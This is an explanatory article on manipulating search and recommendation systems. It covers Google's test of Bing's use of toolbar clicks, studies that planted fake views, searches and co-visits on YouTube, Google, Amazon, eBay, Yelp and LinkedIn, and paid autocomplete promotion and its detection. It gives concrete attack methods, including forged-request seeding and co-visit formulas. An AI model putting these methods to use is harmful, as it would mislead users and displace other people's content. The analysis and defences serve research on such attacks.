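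A planted result that nobody clicked would have been the true equivalent of an invented street, but Google published no result of that kind. Its test was better proof than a mapmaker's trap that information had passed from one company to the other, because it produced at least seven separate matches instead of one, but it was weaker proof of copying, because Google had supplied the customer behaviour that Microsoft said it was learning from.

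### Had toolbar users agreed?

Shum's defence depended on customers having chosen to share their data, but Cutts doubted that they knew what they were sharing. He wrote on his blog that his copy of Windows XP had updated itself to Internet Explorer 8 and then offered to show him suggested sites. He didn't think an average person, or his mother, would realise that accepting meant sending Microsoft their Google searches and clicks for use in Bing's rankings.

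Microsoft did disclose most of this in writing. In its privacy policy's warning about search terms, it used the example of somebody searching for "Seattle" on Microsoft's own website. The wording also covered searches on Google, though a reader might not have guessed it. Microsoft also said on the toolbar's installation page that it would use the information it collected to improve its products and services. According to Search Engine Land, users who clicked through to learn more got less detail. Sullivan concluded that Microsoft had technically told users they might be helping Bing in this way, but had "absolutely not" told them explicitly.

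People could also agree to share their data without noticing. Lauren Weinstein, a privacy campaigner, explained in PRIVACY Forum's *One Little Word Explains Google vs. Bing "Search Theft" Debate* (2011) that Microsoft selected the toolbar's data-sharing option in advance, so users who clicked quickly through the installation would leave it on. Microsoft also required members of Bing Rewards, its loyalty scheme, to install the toolbar. In an earlier message to the PRIVACY Forum, Weinstein wrote that other companies' software often came with the option to install a toolbar already ticked, and that some people did not realise they had one.

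Google also had a toolbar, and Cutts claimed on stage that its disclosure was better. He said anyone installing it saw a warning in big red letters that this was "not the usual yada yada". Sullivan checked this for Search Engine Land's *Turning The Tables On The Google Toolbar & Disclosure Claims* (2011). The warning had existed in 2003, and a version of it in 2007, but it did not appear when he installed the toolbar in Internet Explorer and in Firefox. He saw an ordinary screen of small print, which showed the first of more than 75 subsections of terms dated April 2007 and linked to the privacy policy.

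Google then asked users whether they wanted "enhanced features", and explained that these required the toolbar to send Google the address of each site they visited. In Internet Explorer the choices were to enable the features or be asked later, with no button to refuse. Weinstein still preferred Google's approach, because users had to make a choice to get past the screen.

| | Suggested Sites | Bing Toolbar | Google Toolbar |
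| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How users agreed | Said yes to an offer of suggested sites | Left a preselected option switched on | Chose to enable "enhanced features" |
| What the company disclosed | It would receive the addresses of sites visited, possibly with search terms | It would collect searches and sites visited, to improve its products and services | It would receive the addresses of sites visited, and could use them to improve its services |
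| What it left out | Clicks on Google could affect Bing's rankings | Clicks on Google could affect Bing's rankings | Google measured the speed of sites and used it in ranking |

Google was therefore not much more open about ranking in its toolbar than Microsoft was in its software, but that doesn't show whether Google used the data as Bing did. Singhal first told Search Engine Land that Google had "never used those URLs or data to put any results on Google's results page". Sullivan pointed out that Google did use toolbar data to measure site speed, a ranking signal since 2010. In a later, narrower statement quoted by Softpedia, Singhal said Google did not use "search activity on other search engines" to influence its results.

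Edelman was unimpressed, because Google's privacy policy allowed it to perform the same analysis as Bing, and because Cutts had once called using toolbar data to improve search "a good idea". Neither point shows that Google performed that analysis. Weinstein, who asked Google directly and got a denial, reasoned that the company would have been incredibly stupid to complain publicly about something it did itself. A test could have provided better evidence than either argument. One reader of Mehdi's post on Microsoft's blog suggested running Google's experiment in reverse, by planting results on Bing and clicking on them in Google's browser, Chrome.

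Tunkelang agreed with Google that toolbar users probably didn't know they were helping Bing compete with it. But he doubted that they would stop if they found out, since most had no stake in the rivalry and might even benefit from a stronger Bing. He may well have been right, but Microsoft could have tested this by adding a sentence about Bing's rankings to the installation screen.

The argument about copying would have remained even if users had been fully informed. A person can reasonably claim the right to tell Microsoft which page they opened. But Google objected that their choice of page also revealed how Google had ranked it, and no user could give permission on Google's behalf. Tunkelang replied that Google should be careful with this argument, because it came close to claiming that Google owned its users' clicks.

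### What happened afterwards

By the end of the week, neither company disputed that clicks on Google could influence what Bing displayed. Mehdi argued that Microsoft had already disclosed its use of clickstream data in a June 2009 report by Directions on Microsoft, though Search Engine Land noted that only members could read the report. The size of the effect on ordinary searches remained unknown.

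The companies never agreed on whether the practice was wrong. Sullivan reported that Google's Singhal was "hesitant" to call it illegal, since Google had not technically lost anything and still had its own results. Weinstein, who thought Microsoft's conduct was unethical, conceded in the message to the PRIVACY Forum that its claim that the sharing was voluntary might hold up in court. Publicly, Google asked only that Microsoft stop.

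Microsoft did not agree to stop, and Cutts's remark in 2012, which Search Engine Roundtable reported, suggests that it had not stopped by then. Stopping completely might also have been difficult, because Google supplied search results to many other websites and did not disclose all of them. Search Engine Land observed that Bing could ignore every click on Google's own pages and still pick up Google's rankings from these sites. Google promised to tell toolbar users more clearly that it tracked their browsing.

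Regulators later took up the question of who may learn from clicks on Google. The European Commission's order of July 2026 entitles rival search engines to some of the kind of information that Singhal had accused Bing of cheating to get.

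## Researchers' attacks on YouTube, Google, Amazon and other live sites

After Google's test of Bing, academic researchers also began planting signals on live websites to find out whether an outsider could control what YouTube, Google, Amazon and similar services recommend, and how much effort it would take. The two best-known studies, from 2013 and 2017, describe systems that the companies have since changed, so their numbers are not a guide to how these sites behave today.

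Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, added false activity to one person's history, which changed only what that person saw. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, added false co-visits to the records a site keeps about all its visitors, which changed recommendations for everyone. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) describes the difference as one of timing, with poisoning attacks corrupting a system while it is learning and pollution attacks misleading it once it is in use.

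### False activity in one person's history

Xing and colleagues used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site in the background. If the visitor is logged in to YouTube, YouTube may record a view the visitor never chose to make. The attacker doesn't need the visitor's password or a flaw in the browser.

The attacker first works out roughly how the service uses a person's history, from published papers or by experimenting. The attacker then picks a "seed", a small set of views or searches that should lead the service to recommend the target item. Finally, the attacker's web page adds the seed to the history of anyone who visits the page while the service is tracking them.

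At that time, YouTube listed 20 to 40 suggested videos beside the one playing and chose two of them based on the viewer's history. The researchers drew 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and picked 25 target videos from each. For each channel, they planted seed views in a new account, then opened 114 unrelated videos to see what YouTube suggested. Target videos filled both personalised slots every time, for all 100 channels.

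Those channels were already popular, but the attack also worked for an unknown channel. The researchers uploaded two three-minute videos and asked volunteers to watch them one after the other, which gave the videos 65 and 68 views. That was enough for YouTube to treat them as related. When the researchers planted a view of one video in a new account, YouTube recommended the other, which it did not do for new accounts without a planted view.

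A new account is the easiest to attack because it has no viewing history besides the planted views. The researchers therefore repeated the attack on 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, using 15 videos from one channel whose videos had about 2,000 views each. Each volunteer then watched three videos of their own choice. For 14 of them (64%), at least one target video appeared beside all three.

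Ten volunteers let the researchers examine their histories, which ranged from a few hundred videos to tens of thousands. Longer histories generally gave more protection, but one account with almost 3,500 earlier views still showed a target nearly 80% of the time, probably because YouTube favoured long videos. Most of the channel's videos ran for 22 minutes, longer than the videos YouTube would otherwise have suggested to this user. The test used only one channel, so the 64% figure could easily have been higher or lower for another.

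The volunteers watched their three videos straight after the attack, so the test doesn't show how long the effect lasted. The researchers thought it would last for some time, since YouTube was still basing recommendations on videos that volunteers had watched two weeks earlier.

### Google results for a few minutes, or for longer

Google personalised search results in two ways. It used a person's last few searches as context, so someone who searched for "inexpensive furniture" and then "maternity clothes" would tend to see cheap maternity clothes. It also built a longer-term profile from the person's whole search history. Xing and colleagues attacked each method separately by planting searches related to the page they wanted to promote.

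The researchers counted an attack as a success if a page that started in positions two to ten moved up at all, or if one that started on the second or third page of results reached the first page of results. For attacks on the long-term profile, the page also had to keep its new position through 20 unrelated searches.

| | Attack on recent context | Attack on long-term profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
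| Pages in positions 2 to 10 that moved up | 371 of 846 (44%) | 851 of 4,959 (17%) |
| Lower pages that reached the first page of results | 358 of 1,290 (28%) | 80 of 11,020 (under 1%) |
| How long the effect lasted | Four searches or ten minutes, whichever came first | 72% of a sample of 100 survived 60 more searches |
| Successful attacks that also worked on ten volunteers' accounts | 97% | 78% |

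An attacker could thus have a large effect for a few minutes or a small one for much longer. Even the large effect usually moved a page only one or two places. Raising a page from tenth place worked 62.8% of the time with recent context, but raising one from second to first worked only 1.1% of the time.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose their pages and searches. The attack on recent context needed a keyword that described the target page and none of its competitors. Of the about 90,000 pages that listed keywords in their code, only 2,136 ended up in the test. An arbitrary page would presumably have done worse, although its owner could have added a distinctive keyword. For the long-term profile, the researchers tried 25 sets of 25 searches for each page and kept the best set. The 17% is therefore the share of pages for which at least one set worked, and a single set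 would have worked less often.

The 97% success rate covers only attacks that had already worked on an empty account. About a third of all 2,136 pages would have moved in a real user's rankings.

### Amazon's home page

Amazon filled part of its home page with products related to what the visitor had recently viewed, and another part with the top results for the visitor's latest search. It kept both records in the visitor's browser, so even visitors who had not logged in had them. To promote a product, Xing and colleagues planted either a view of a related product or a search for words from the promoted product's name.

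The researchers tried this in early 2013 on the 100 best-selling products in each of Amazon's 32 categories. On average, about 78% of the products appeared on the home page, with little difference between planted views and planted searches. Gift cards had the lowest rate, at 5%. They had nearly identical names, and a search for any of them brought up Amazon's own cards. Films and television reached 25%, mainly because Amazon recommended a whole series, or its first or latest episode, instead of the episode the researchers were promoting.

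The attack was weaker for unpopular products. The researchers also tried 3,000 randomly chosen products, and planted views had at least a 50% chance of working only for those ranked in roughly the top 2,000 of their category. Amazon based these recommendations on which products people bought together, and it had few such records for products that hardly anyone bought. A planted view could only trigger recommendations for products that other customers had already bought with the viewed one, so sparse data made this attack harder, although it usually makes a ranking easier to manipulate.

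An attacker who wants to promote an obscure item therefore has to create the connections, and that means changing the site's shared data.

### How planted co-visits change a list for everyone

Many sites show a list on each item's page under a heading such as "People who viewed this also viewed". To build it, a site can count the co-visits for each pair of items. It can't simply rank by that count, because hugely popular items would then appear on every list. Instead it divides by a function of how popular the two items are:

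similarity of i and j = co-visits of i and j / f(views of i, views of j)

Yang and colleagues, relying on papers by the companies' engineers, say that YouTube used the product of the two view counts for f, and Amazon used the square root of that product. The site ranks all other items by similarity to the one on screen and displays the top few.

The attacker chooses an anchor item, and has software visit the anchor and the target item together until the target appears on the anchor's list. The target only has to beat the last item on the list. Suppose this rival has 500 co-visits with the anchor and 2,000 views in all, and the target has 200 views and no co-visits with the anchor. If the attacker plants w co-visits, the target's own views rise to 200 + w. The anchor's views rise as well, but under YouTube's formula they divide both scores equally and cancel out. The target overtakes the rival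 when

w / (200 + w) > 500 / 2,000

which takes 67 planted co-visits. If the rival instead has 50 co-visits with the anchor and 5,000 views, the right-hand side is only 0.01, and 3 planted co-visits are enough. The second rival is more popular overall but much easier to beat, because few of its viewers also watched the anchor.

The same attack would have required more co-visits under Amazon's formula, which takes a square root that reduces the penalty for being popular. The target would have needed 233 co-visits to beat the first rival and 11 to beat the second.

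YouTube's formula strongly favours obscure videos. A video with a single view, by someone who also watched the anchor, has the highest possible ratio of co-visits to views. YouTube therefore left out videos with fewer views than a set threshold. If the threshold were 500 views, the target in the example would need 300 more before YouTube would consider it, however weak the rival was. Planted co-visits count towards the threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to plant separate views to reach it.

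### Spending a limited budget

An attacker can plant only so many co-visits before running out of computers or attracting attention. Yang and colleagues therefore treated the choice of anchors as an optimisation problem. They estimated the chance that the next visitor to the site would open a given anchor by dividing the anchor's past views by the views of all items on the site. The attacker tries to maximise

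the sum of these chances over all chosen anchors

while keeping the total number of planted co-visits within the budget.

The best anchors are often less popular items. An attacker who can make 100 co-visits might use 90 on one anchor with 10,000 views, or 30 on each of three anchors with 4,000 views. The second option takes the same number of co-visits but puts the target on pages with 12,000 past views in total. In a simulation with 100,000 invented items, choosing anchors this way did substantially better than starting with the most popular items or picking anchors at random.

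The method calculates how many co-visits to plant for each anchor separately, but under YouTube's formula, planting views with one anchor lowers the target's ratio with the others. In the example above, 67 planted co-visits gave the target 267 views and a ratio of 67/267, just over the rival's 0.25. If the attacker then plants another 67 with a second, identical anchor, the target has 334 views. Its ratio with each anchor is now 67/334, or 0.20, so it drops off the first list without getting onto the second. If each view of the target pairs it with one anchor, its ratios across all anchors can't add up to more than 1. A video could therefore get onto hundreds of lists only if the rivals on most of them had very weak connections to the anchor. The researchers' software partly made up for this by checking the lists every 12 hours and choosing new anchors where planting had failed.

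The calculation also needs the co-visit counts and the threshold, which only an insider would know in full. On YouTube, anyone could see the recommendation lists and view counts, and the researchers estimated the rest. For instance, they estimated the threshold as the view count of the least popular video on any list they had collected. On eBay and Amazon they could see only the lists, so they also guessed each item's popularity from clues such as its number of reviews. In the simulation, an attacker with this little information still achieved almost a third of what an insider could.

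The same method can push an item off a list. Because the attacker can't delete genuine co-visits, they promote the items ranked just below the target until those items overtake it. This takes more effort because the attacker has to promote several items.

### Three weeks on five live sites

Yang and colleagues used one ordinary server to test the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They spent about a week estimating the missing numbers and then three weeks planting co-visits. On each site, they chose 40 items at random and tried to promote 20 and demote the other 20. They looked for anchors that had similar keywords to the target or were in the same category.

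YouTube was the most vulnerable. The software planted about 2,400 co-visits every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 over the three weeks. By the end, the average promoted video appeared on the lists of more than 200 anchor videos. More than half of the chosen anchors showed the intended change, for both promotion and demotion. Some targets might have got onto a related video's list without help, but over half of them are unlikely to have done so within three weeks.

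However, the researchers chose only anchors with 500 to 10,000 views, because more popular videos would have needed more computing power than they had. The anchors on which a promoted video appeared had over 600,000 past views in total, an average of no more than about 3,000 each. Those views covered each anchor's whole time on YouTube, so far fewer people would have seen the planted recommendation during the test. The attack clearly moved the target items, but the researchers didn't measure how many people clicked on the recommendation, so it is unknown whether the attack changed what anyone watched.

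In a separate test, the researchers tried to get a video recommended to particular people. They created 25 victim accounts, each of which watched up to 100 random videos and liked or subscribed to some of them. Using only each account's public lists of likes and subscriptions, the researchers planted co-visits between those videos and the target video. The more co-visits they planted, the more of the accounts received the target as a recommendation. Unlike the 2013 attack, this one did not require forging activity in the victims' own histories.

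Results on the other four sites were weaker, for various reasons:

- eBay hid its view counts, so the software wasted many co-visits on anchors that it had misjudged. It reached fewer anchors than on YouTube and succeeded with a smaller share of them. eBay also gave much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors, and the researchers had to create ten accounts.
- Amazon based this kind of list on views only for products that had sold fewer than about five times in some period. Once a product sold more, Amazon switched to a list based on purchases, which would have been expensive to fake. The researchers left out anchors that switched during the test, so their results cover only slow-selling products.
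- Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, had room for only three recommendations on each page, and recommended restaurants only within the same city. A promoted restaurant still reached more than 20 lists on average. Some of the restaurants already on the lists never moved, possibly because they had paid for the place or because Yelp also used reviews.
- LinkedIn, a professional network, demanded so much personal information that the researchers used five real people's accounts. Promoted profiles gained about 15 lists each, among some 1,200 people.

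### Later tests of the same services

In the most direct follow-up, two years later, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019, *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*) considered an attacker who alters unencrypted web pages in transit, for instance on public wifi, so that the reader's browser silently opens chosen videos or products. They used their own software to imitate the resulting co-visits for a week or two on YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and the Chinese app store 360 App Market. They paired each target with one anchor and checked whether the target joined the anchor's list, either for everyone or only for the logged-in user whose account had made the visits.

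| Site | Changed for everyone | Changed for the logged-in user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | 7 of 100 pairs | 68% of pairs, averaged over nine users |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Taobao | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| 360 App Market | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

The success rate may have fallen from over half to 7% partly because the later test used more popular anchors. These had 2.4 million views on average, hundreds of times more than those of 2017, and the seven that changed averaged only 75,700. Zhang and colleagues thought that YouTube was probably detecting some fake co-visits, but also that they had made the test harder by not seeking out unpopular videos. Among the well-known tests, there is no published repeat using anchors with few views, so the two effects can't yet be separated.

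The drop on Yelp is more striking, from more than 20 lists per restaurant to no successes in 50 attempts. The methods differed here too, because the later researchers tried one anchor per restaurant and did not replace it if it failed. Yelp might have changed its system, or the attack might have failed only at those 50 anchors.

Zhang and colleagues' results for individual YouTube users agree better with the earlier work. They also planted views in nine accounts' histories and found, as Xing and colleagues had, that accounts with little history were easier to influence. Planted views had no effect on Taobao's personalised home page, apparently because the company used it for products it wanted to promote.

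Likes and comments had more effect than views alone. The researchers used nine accounts to like both videos in each of 100 pairs and leave short comments such as "I like it". YouTube then changed its public recommendations for 15 of the pairs. The anchor videos in those 15 pairs averaged 3 million views, so being popular did not fully protect them.

In *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals* (2016), Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues measured how well YouTube removes fake views from its counters. Their software played the same video 20 times a day from a single internet address. YouTube's public counter included only about 7% of these views, but the counter it used to calculate advertising income included 82%. A company can evidently filter the same views differently for different purposes, so the recommender may still use views that the public counter rejects.

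YouTube may also remove views well after it first counts them. In *A View into YouTube View Fraud*, Kuchhal and Li (2022) followed videos whose owners had apparently paid for views on 123Movies, a pirate streaming site that made people watch a YouTube video before their film. Most of the videos gained views in the first few days, but within a week the median video was losing them. Kuchhal and Li could see view counts but not recommendations. If YouTube corrected its co-visit records in the same way, some of the changes the 2017 study recorded would have disappeared later, but that study lasted only three weeks.

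### Hiding view counts and other defences

Yang and colleagues proposed that sites stop showing exact view counts, since the attacker uses them to work out how many co-visits each anchor needs. A site could hide the count or round it. In their talk slides, they gave the example of a video with 3,827 views, which YouTube could label "3500+" or "2000+".

They tested rounding only in their simulation. Rounding counts to steps of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, to about the level of an attacker who could see no counts at all. But steps of 2,000 are very coarse for that simulation, where items had between 100 and 20,000 views and the distribution the researchers used would put roughly 95% of them below 2,000. Almost every item would have shown the same count, so visitors as well as the attacker would have lost most of the information. This would be a considerable drawback on YouTube,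 where view counts help people choose what to watch.

The live results also suggest this, since the attack worked better on YouTube, which displayed view counts, than on eBay, which didn't. But the two sites differed in many other ways, and eBay's preference for registered users could explain some of the gap. Hiding the counts also doesn't remove the underlying weakness, because the attacker can keep planting until the target appears, though this wastes some effort.

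The researchers suggested several defences that they didn't test:

- A site could show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, to anyone who opens too many pages in a short time. None of the five sites did so. Programs and hired workers can solve these puzzles, so they would slow an attacker down without stopping the attack.
- A site could give more weight to registered users and limit how many co-visits each user can add to a pair of items. eBay already did the first of these, which reduced the problem but didn't prevent the attack.
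- A site could look for suspicious patterns, such as an unpopular item that suddenly gains many co-visits. The researchers couldn't try this because only the sites know when each visit took place.

Researchers with access to shopping data have since worked on detection. On Taobao, groups of hired clickers open popular products and poor ones together so that the shop will recommend the poor ones. This is the same attack carried out by hand, and researchers call it "Ride Item's Coattails". *Large-scale Fake Click Detection for E-commerce Recommendation Systems* (2021) reports quick and effective detection of such attacks in real shopping data. Detection can also wrongly exclude views by real people. When Marciel and colleagues recruited people to watch their videos, YouTube's public counter left out about 2% of views by people who came from social media and 10% of views by people hired through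 a crowdsourcing site. The researchers treated both as errors. For a ranking system, however, the hired people's views are much like views bought from a seller, and YouTube still counted 90% of them.

False activity in one person's history needs a different defence. A site can put a secret token in each of its own pages and reject requests that lack it, which blocks requests forged by other sites. Xing and colleagues pointed out that this check would also stop the companies from collecting genuine activity on other people's websites. Encrypting web pages, which was less common when Zhang and colleagues wrote, prevents the tampering on public wifi that they described.

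### Was it right to test on live sites?

Yang and colleagues defended their experiment by saying they knew of no way to get the results without affecting live systems. They argued that the risks were very low, because the attack altered a tiny part of each site's data and at worst a user would see an odd recommendation. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies and followed the sites' policies on testing for vulnerabilities. They also confirmed that the study was exempt from review by an institutional review board, the committee that checks university research involving people.

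Researchers had good reason to run some kind of live test. The companies kept their systems secret, and a simulation can't reveal that eBay gives less weight to anonymous visitors or that Amazon switches to relying on purchases. Criminals could have used the method anyway, and users benefit if companies learn about a weakness first.

But this defence considers only the sites and their users, not the people whose items were on the lists. A recommendation list has a fixed number of places, so each planted recommendation pushes another one off. On YouTube, 20 promoted videos on more than 200 lists each would have displaced over 4,000 recommendations, most of them for other people's videos. The demotion tests were more troubling, because the researchers spent three weeks trying to make 20 items on each site less visible. These included real restaurants on Yelp and real people's profiles on LinkedIn.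 The researchers picked targets at random from pages their software had collected, so they probably hadn't asked the owners. The harm to any one restaurant was probably tiny, but the owner had no say in it and no way of finding out.

On YouTube at least, the researchers could have avoided part of this by uploading their own videos as targets. To test demotion, they could have promoted one of their own videos and then tried to push it back down. Other people's videos would still have lost places, but the researchers would not have deliberately targeted anyone outside the team. Marciel and colleagues mostly worked this way. They planted views on videos they had uploaded under meaningless names, and when they needed videos with an existing audience, they got the uploaders' permission. But their question was easier to study this way, since a view counter can be tested without changing what anyone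 else sees.

Xing and colleagues could also protect the public more easily, because false activity in a history affects only one account. They used new accounts and volunteers, and limited the volunteers to one channel to spare them inconvenience. In 2010, Google's engineers protected the public by choosing queries that nobody would type. That was not possible for a study of recommendations on pages people were already visiting.

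Zhang and colleagues justified their attacks much as the 2017 study did, saying that they worked on a small scale, used few accounts and did not tamper with public networks. They would not post fake reviews on Yelp, which might have misled diners, but they did post insincere comments on real YouTube videos. The distinction is reasonable if what matters is whether readers might act on a false statement. It is a weaker defense of the effect on the owners of other videos, who lost places to the 15 that the likes and comments promoted.

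Researchers who study fake profiles, the invented users who mislead systems that learn from ratings, can avoid affecting real shops or viewers by training their own recommender. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), for example, counts an attack as successful if the target item reaches the recommendation lists of genuine users set aside for testing. However, such a test can't show whether a live site would have caught the fake users.

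## Fake queries and search autocomplete

Companies openly sell planted searches that put a client's name into autocomplete, the list of queries a search engine suggests as someone types. In *Game of Missuggestions*, Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018) examined 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo, and judged that promoters had manipulated 0.48% of Google's, 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's.

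### How a phrase becomes a suggestion

Search engines build autocomplete mainly from their logs of past queries. Google says its systems start with common and trending queries that match what a person has typed, then adjust for language and location, so someone typing "driving test" in California gets different suggestions from someone in Ontario. According to its help page, Google also considers a person's own past searches and may predict words from patterns across the web.

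The simplest form of autocomplete ranks completions by popularity, with a separate list for every possible beginning of a query. Suppose that each week 60 people search for "garden sheds leeds", 25 for "garden sheds lincoln" and 10 for "garden sheds luton". An engine that shows the three most common completions will suggest these to anyone who types "garden sheds l". Eleven planted searches a week for "garden sheds lumley brothers" would push out Luton, and 61 would put Lumley Brothers at the top. Getting the firm suggested to everyone who types only "garden sheds" would take far more planted searches, because all the popular searches that begin with those words compete for the three places.

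Real search engines also favour queries that are rising quickly, which helps a burst of planted searches, but they try to discard fake queries. Once a planted phrase appears among the suggestions, genuine users may select it, and their searches can help keep it there.

### From the client to the searcher

Wang and colleagues learned how the trade works by talking to sellers and buying a promotion. The client tells the seller the trigger words, the phrase to be suggested and the length of the promotion. The seller arranges searches for the full phrase. One American firm hired people to search for it on Google, click on the client's site and then click on a link there. Users of Seopmb, a Chinese tool, earn points towards promoting their own phrases by letting it run searches in their browsers. Another Chinese service, iXiala, supplied code that made the browsers of a website's visitors submit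 searches in the background, and the researchers found this code on about 10,000 sites.

If enough of the fake searches get past the engine's filters, the phrase joins the autocomplete suggestions. In May 2017, one of Google's suggestions for "online backup free download" included "strongvault", the name of a backup program that installed advertising software. Few other web pages mention such a name, so a searcher who picks the suggestion gets results full of the client's pages, and the client doesn't have to outrank better-known competitors for the original query. A page promoting StrongVault ranked high in the results for the suggested phrase but did not appear in the results for "online backup free download" alone. When the researchers opened the page, it redirected them to a site offering suspicious code to download.

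The researchers attributed at least 20% of cases to underground advertising, including ads for gambling and malware, but most clients were probably selling something more ordinary.

The researchers bought a promotion that put their own phrase first in the autocomplete list within a month. During the promotion, their website received an average of 5.4 visits a day from Google, or roughly 160 in a month, from 102 different computers. That is very little traffic, although some workers may have searched without visiting the site. The researchers tested only one phrase and did not compare it with a similar phrase that wasn't promoted.

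### Detecting manipulation without the logs

Only a search engine can see who typed a query, so Wang and colleagues built Sacabuche, which looks for signs of manipulation in the suggestions themselves and in the search results they lead to. They collected search engines' suggestions for a million popular search phrases and 900 gambling and pharmaceutical terms, then used those suggestions as new search phrases to find more. They repeated the collection daily from February to May 2017.

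Sacabuche first compares the meanings of the trigger and the suggestion. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. For "online backup free download", the suggestion "online backup software free download" scores 0.96 for similarity, while the StrongVault version scores 0.43. The tool also checks for words that rarely appear in ordinary text. This step reduced the 114 million pairs of triggers and suggestions to about a million suspicious ones, so the tool sent the engines over 100 million fewer searches.

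Meaning alone can't settle the matter, because a suggestion naming Norton, a well-known software brand, scores only 0.49. Sacabuche therefore runs a search for the trigger with and without the suggestion, and measures how much the two lists of websites overlap:

overlap = (1 − p) × (A1 + p × A2 + p² × A3 + …)

A1 is 1 if the two lists have the same top result and 0 if they don't, A2 is the share of the top two results that the lists have in common, and so on. The researchers set p at 0.9. A shared site near the top counts in almost every term, so it raises the score more than a shared site further down. The score runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. It averaged 0.08 for known manipulated suggestions and 0.33 for legitimate ones.

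The tool also considers how many results there are, how popular the sites are, and whether the suggested words already appear in the titles of the trigger's results. Norton passes because its name is common in the results for "online backup free download", whereas StrongVault's is missing from the top 100. The method relies on the fact that faking searches is much easier than getting many reputable websites to write about a product.

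Sacabuche flagged about 460,000 pairs, containing about 383,000 manipulated suggestions. On Google, about one in six of the manipulated suggestions ranked in the top three. They lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 for legitimate suggestions, and 39.3% stayed for more than 30 days. The true averages may be longer, because the study covered only three months and some suggestions would have been there before it began or after it ended.

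### How reliable the count is

Google's 0.48% is the 324,610 flagged suggestions divided by the 67 million that the researchers collected from Google. They trained and tested the detector on 150 manipulated suggestions, which promotion companies had published as examples of their work, and 300 legitimate ones. They repeatedly trained it on four fifths of these and tested it on the rest. Of the suggestions it flagged, 96.23% were manipulated (its precision), and it caught 95.63% of the manipulated suggestions (its recall).

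The researchers inspected 1,000 of the flagged pairs by hand and agreed with the tool on 95.4%. But they relied on much the same signs as the tool: a product too obscure to appear in the search results for the trigger, and a suggestion at odds with what the searcher wanted. A little-known company could show both signs simply because a radio advertisement had prompted a few hundred genuine searches. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily verify manipulation, and estimated that about 95% of what they detected involved unpopular products. The 0.48% is therefore better understood as the share of suggestions that resemble the promoters' known work.

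The tool could also miss many manipulated suggestions. Nobody checked the 113 million pairs that were filtered out in the first step, and the recall figure covers only the kind of manipulation that promoters advertise. If a company plants "reviews" after its own name to displace "scam", the tool would probably miss it because the suggestion contains only ordinary words.

Planted insults are hard to identify. Even with access to Bing's logs, Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues often could not tell whether an insulting suggestion about a politician came from an organised campaign or from people who disliked the politician (*On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*, 2020). *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) likewise says deliberate manipulation is hard to prove in the case of Google's suggestions about George Floyd, a Black man whom Minneapolis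 police had killed that May.

The choice of search phrases probably raised the estimate, because many were about subjects on which companies compete for customers. Manipulated suggestions affected 4.13% of triggers about loans but 0.48% of those about travel. Google had banned ads for payday loans, and some lenders were evidently using autocomplete to reach borrowers instead.

### Prices and profits

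The researchers asked five services what they charged and how long a suggestion would take to appear.

| Service | Where it worked | Price | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affordable Reputation Management (US) | Google, Bing, Yahoo, Amazon and others | $370 a month | 1 to 3 months |
| Search Reputation (US) | Google, Bing, Yahoo | $1,200 a month | 3 months |
| Google Autocomplete Changer (US) | Google, Bing, Yahoo | $2,500, fixed | 3 months |
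| Seopmb (China) | Baidu, Sogou, 360 | $1 to $20 a day | 1 month |
| iXiala (China) | Baidu, Sogou, 360, Taobao and others | $2 to $12 a day | 3 to 15 days |

To estimate what clients gained, Wang and colleagues multiplied an average of 584 searches a month for each manipulated phrase by a 71.3% chance that a searcher clicks on a result and an average value of $0.23 a click. This gives about $95 a month, far less than the cheapest American service charged.

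Clients might still have profited, because a single new customer is worth a lot to a lawyer or a lender, and some people may remember a name they saw but didn't select. But the estimate is too high in other ways, because it counts every click as a click on the client's page, and the 584 searches may include the promoters' own.

iXiala told the researchers that it took in $569,000 a week for 465,000 suggestions and paid its operators $54,000, leaving about $515,000. That works out at $1.22 per suggestion per week, which is hard to reconcile with a price of at least $2 a day unless most promotions ran for less than a day or at a large discount. Wang and colleagues presented the figures as anecdotal, and they are weak evidence of the size of the market.

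### Data voids

Planted searches take the least effort when they target a data void, a search term for which relevant information is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people that hardly anyone searches for. Someone who created a few pages about it could easily get them onto the first page of results. A manipulator of autocomplete also has few other queries to outnumber in a data void, and searchers who pick the planted suggestion find few other pages.

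This may explain why two marketers who hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, got opposite results. According to Smartt's *Google Autosuggest Manipulation*, Brent Payne paid $100 for 2,000 searches and got the phrase into Google's suggestions. Wiideman's *Google Autocomplete* notes that the phrase had a low search volume. Dejan Marketing had 1,500 workers search for a commercially valuable term, then for the same term with a brand name added, and saw no change in the suggestions. The branded phrase would have competed with many genuine searches. Location may have mattered too, since India accounted for 283 clicks on a typical day of the test, and searches there may do little to change suggestions elsewhere.

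A void can also open suddenly when news breaks. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Golebiewski and boyd describe how people used Twitter and Reddit to connect the town and the attacker with "Antifa", a label for far-left anti-fascists. They got the word into the search suggestions, and within hours a Newsweek headline had repeated the false claim. The manipulators seem to have planted posts and relied on curious readers to search. But Golebiewski and boyd stress that most objectionable suggestions come from the prejudices of genuine users rather than manipulation.

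### Suggestions planted for one person

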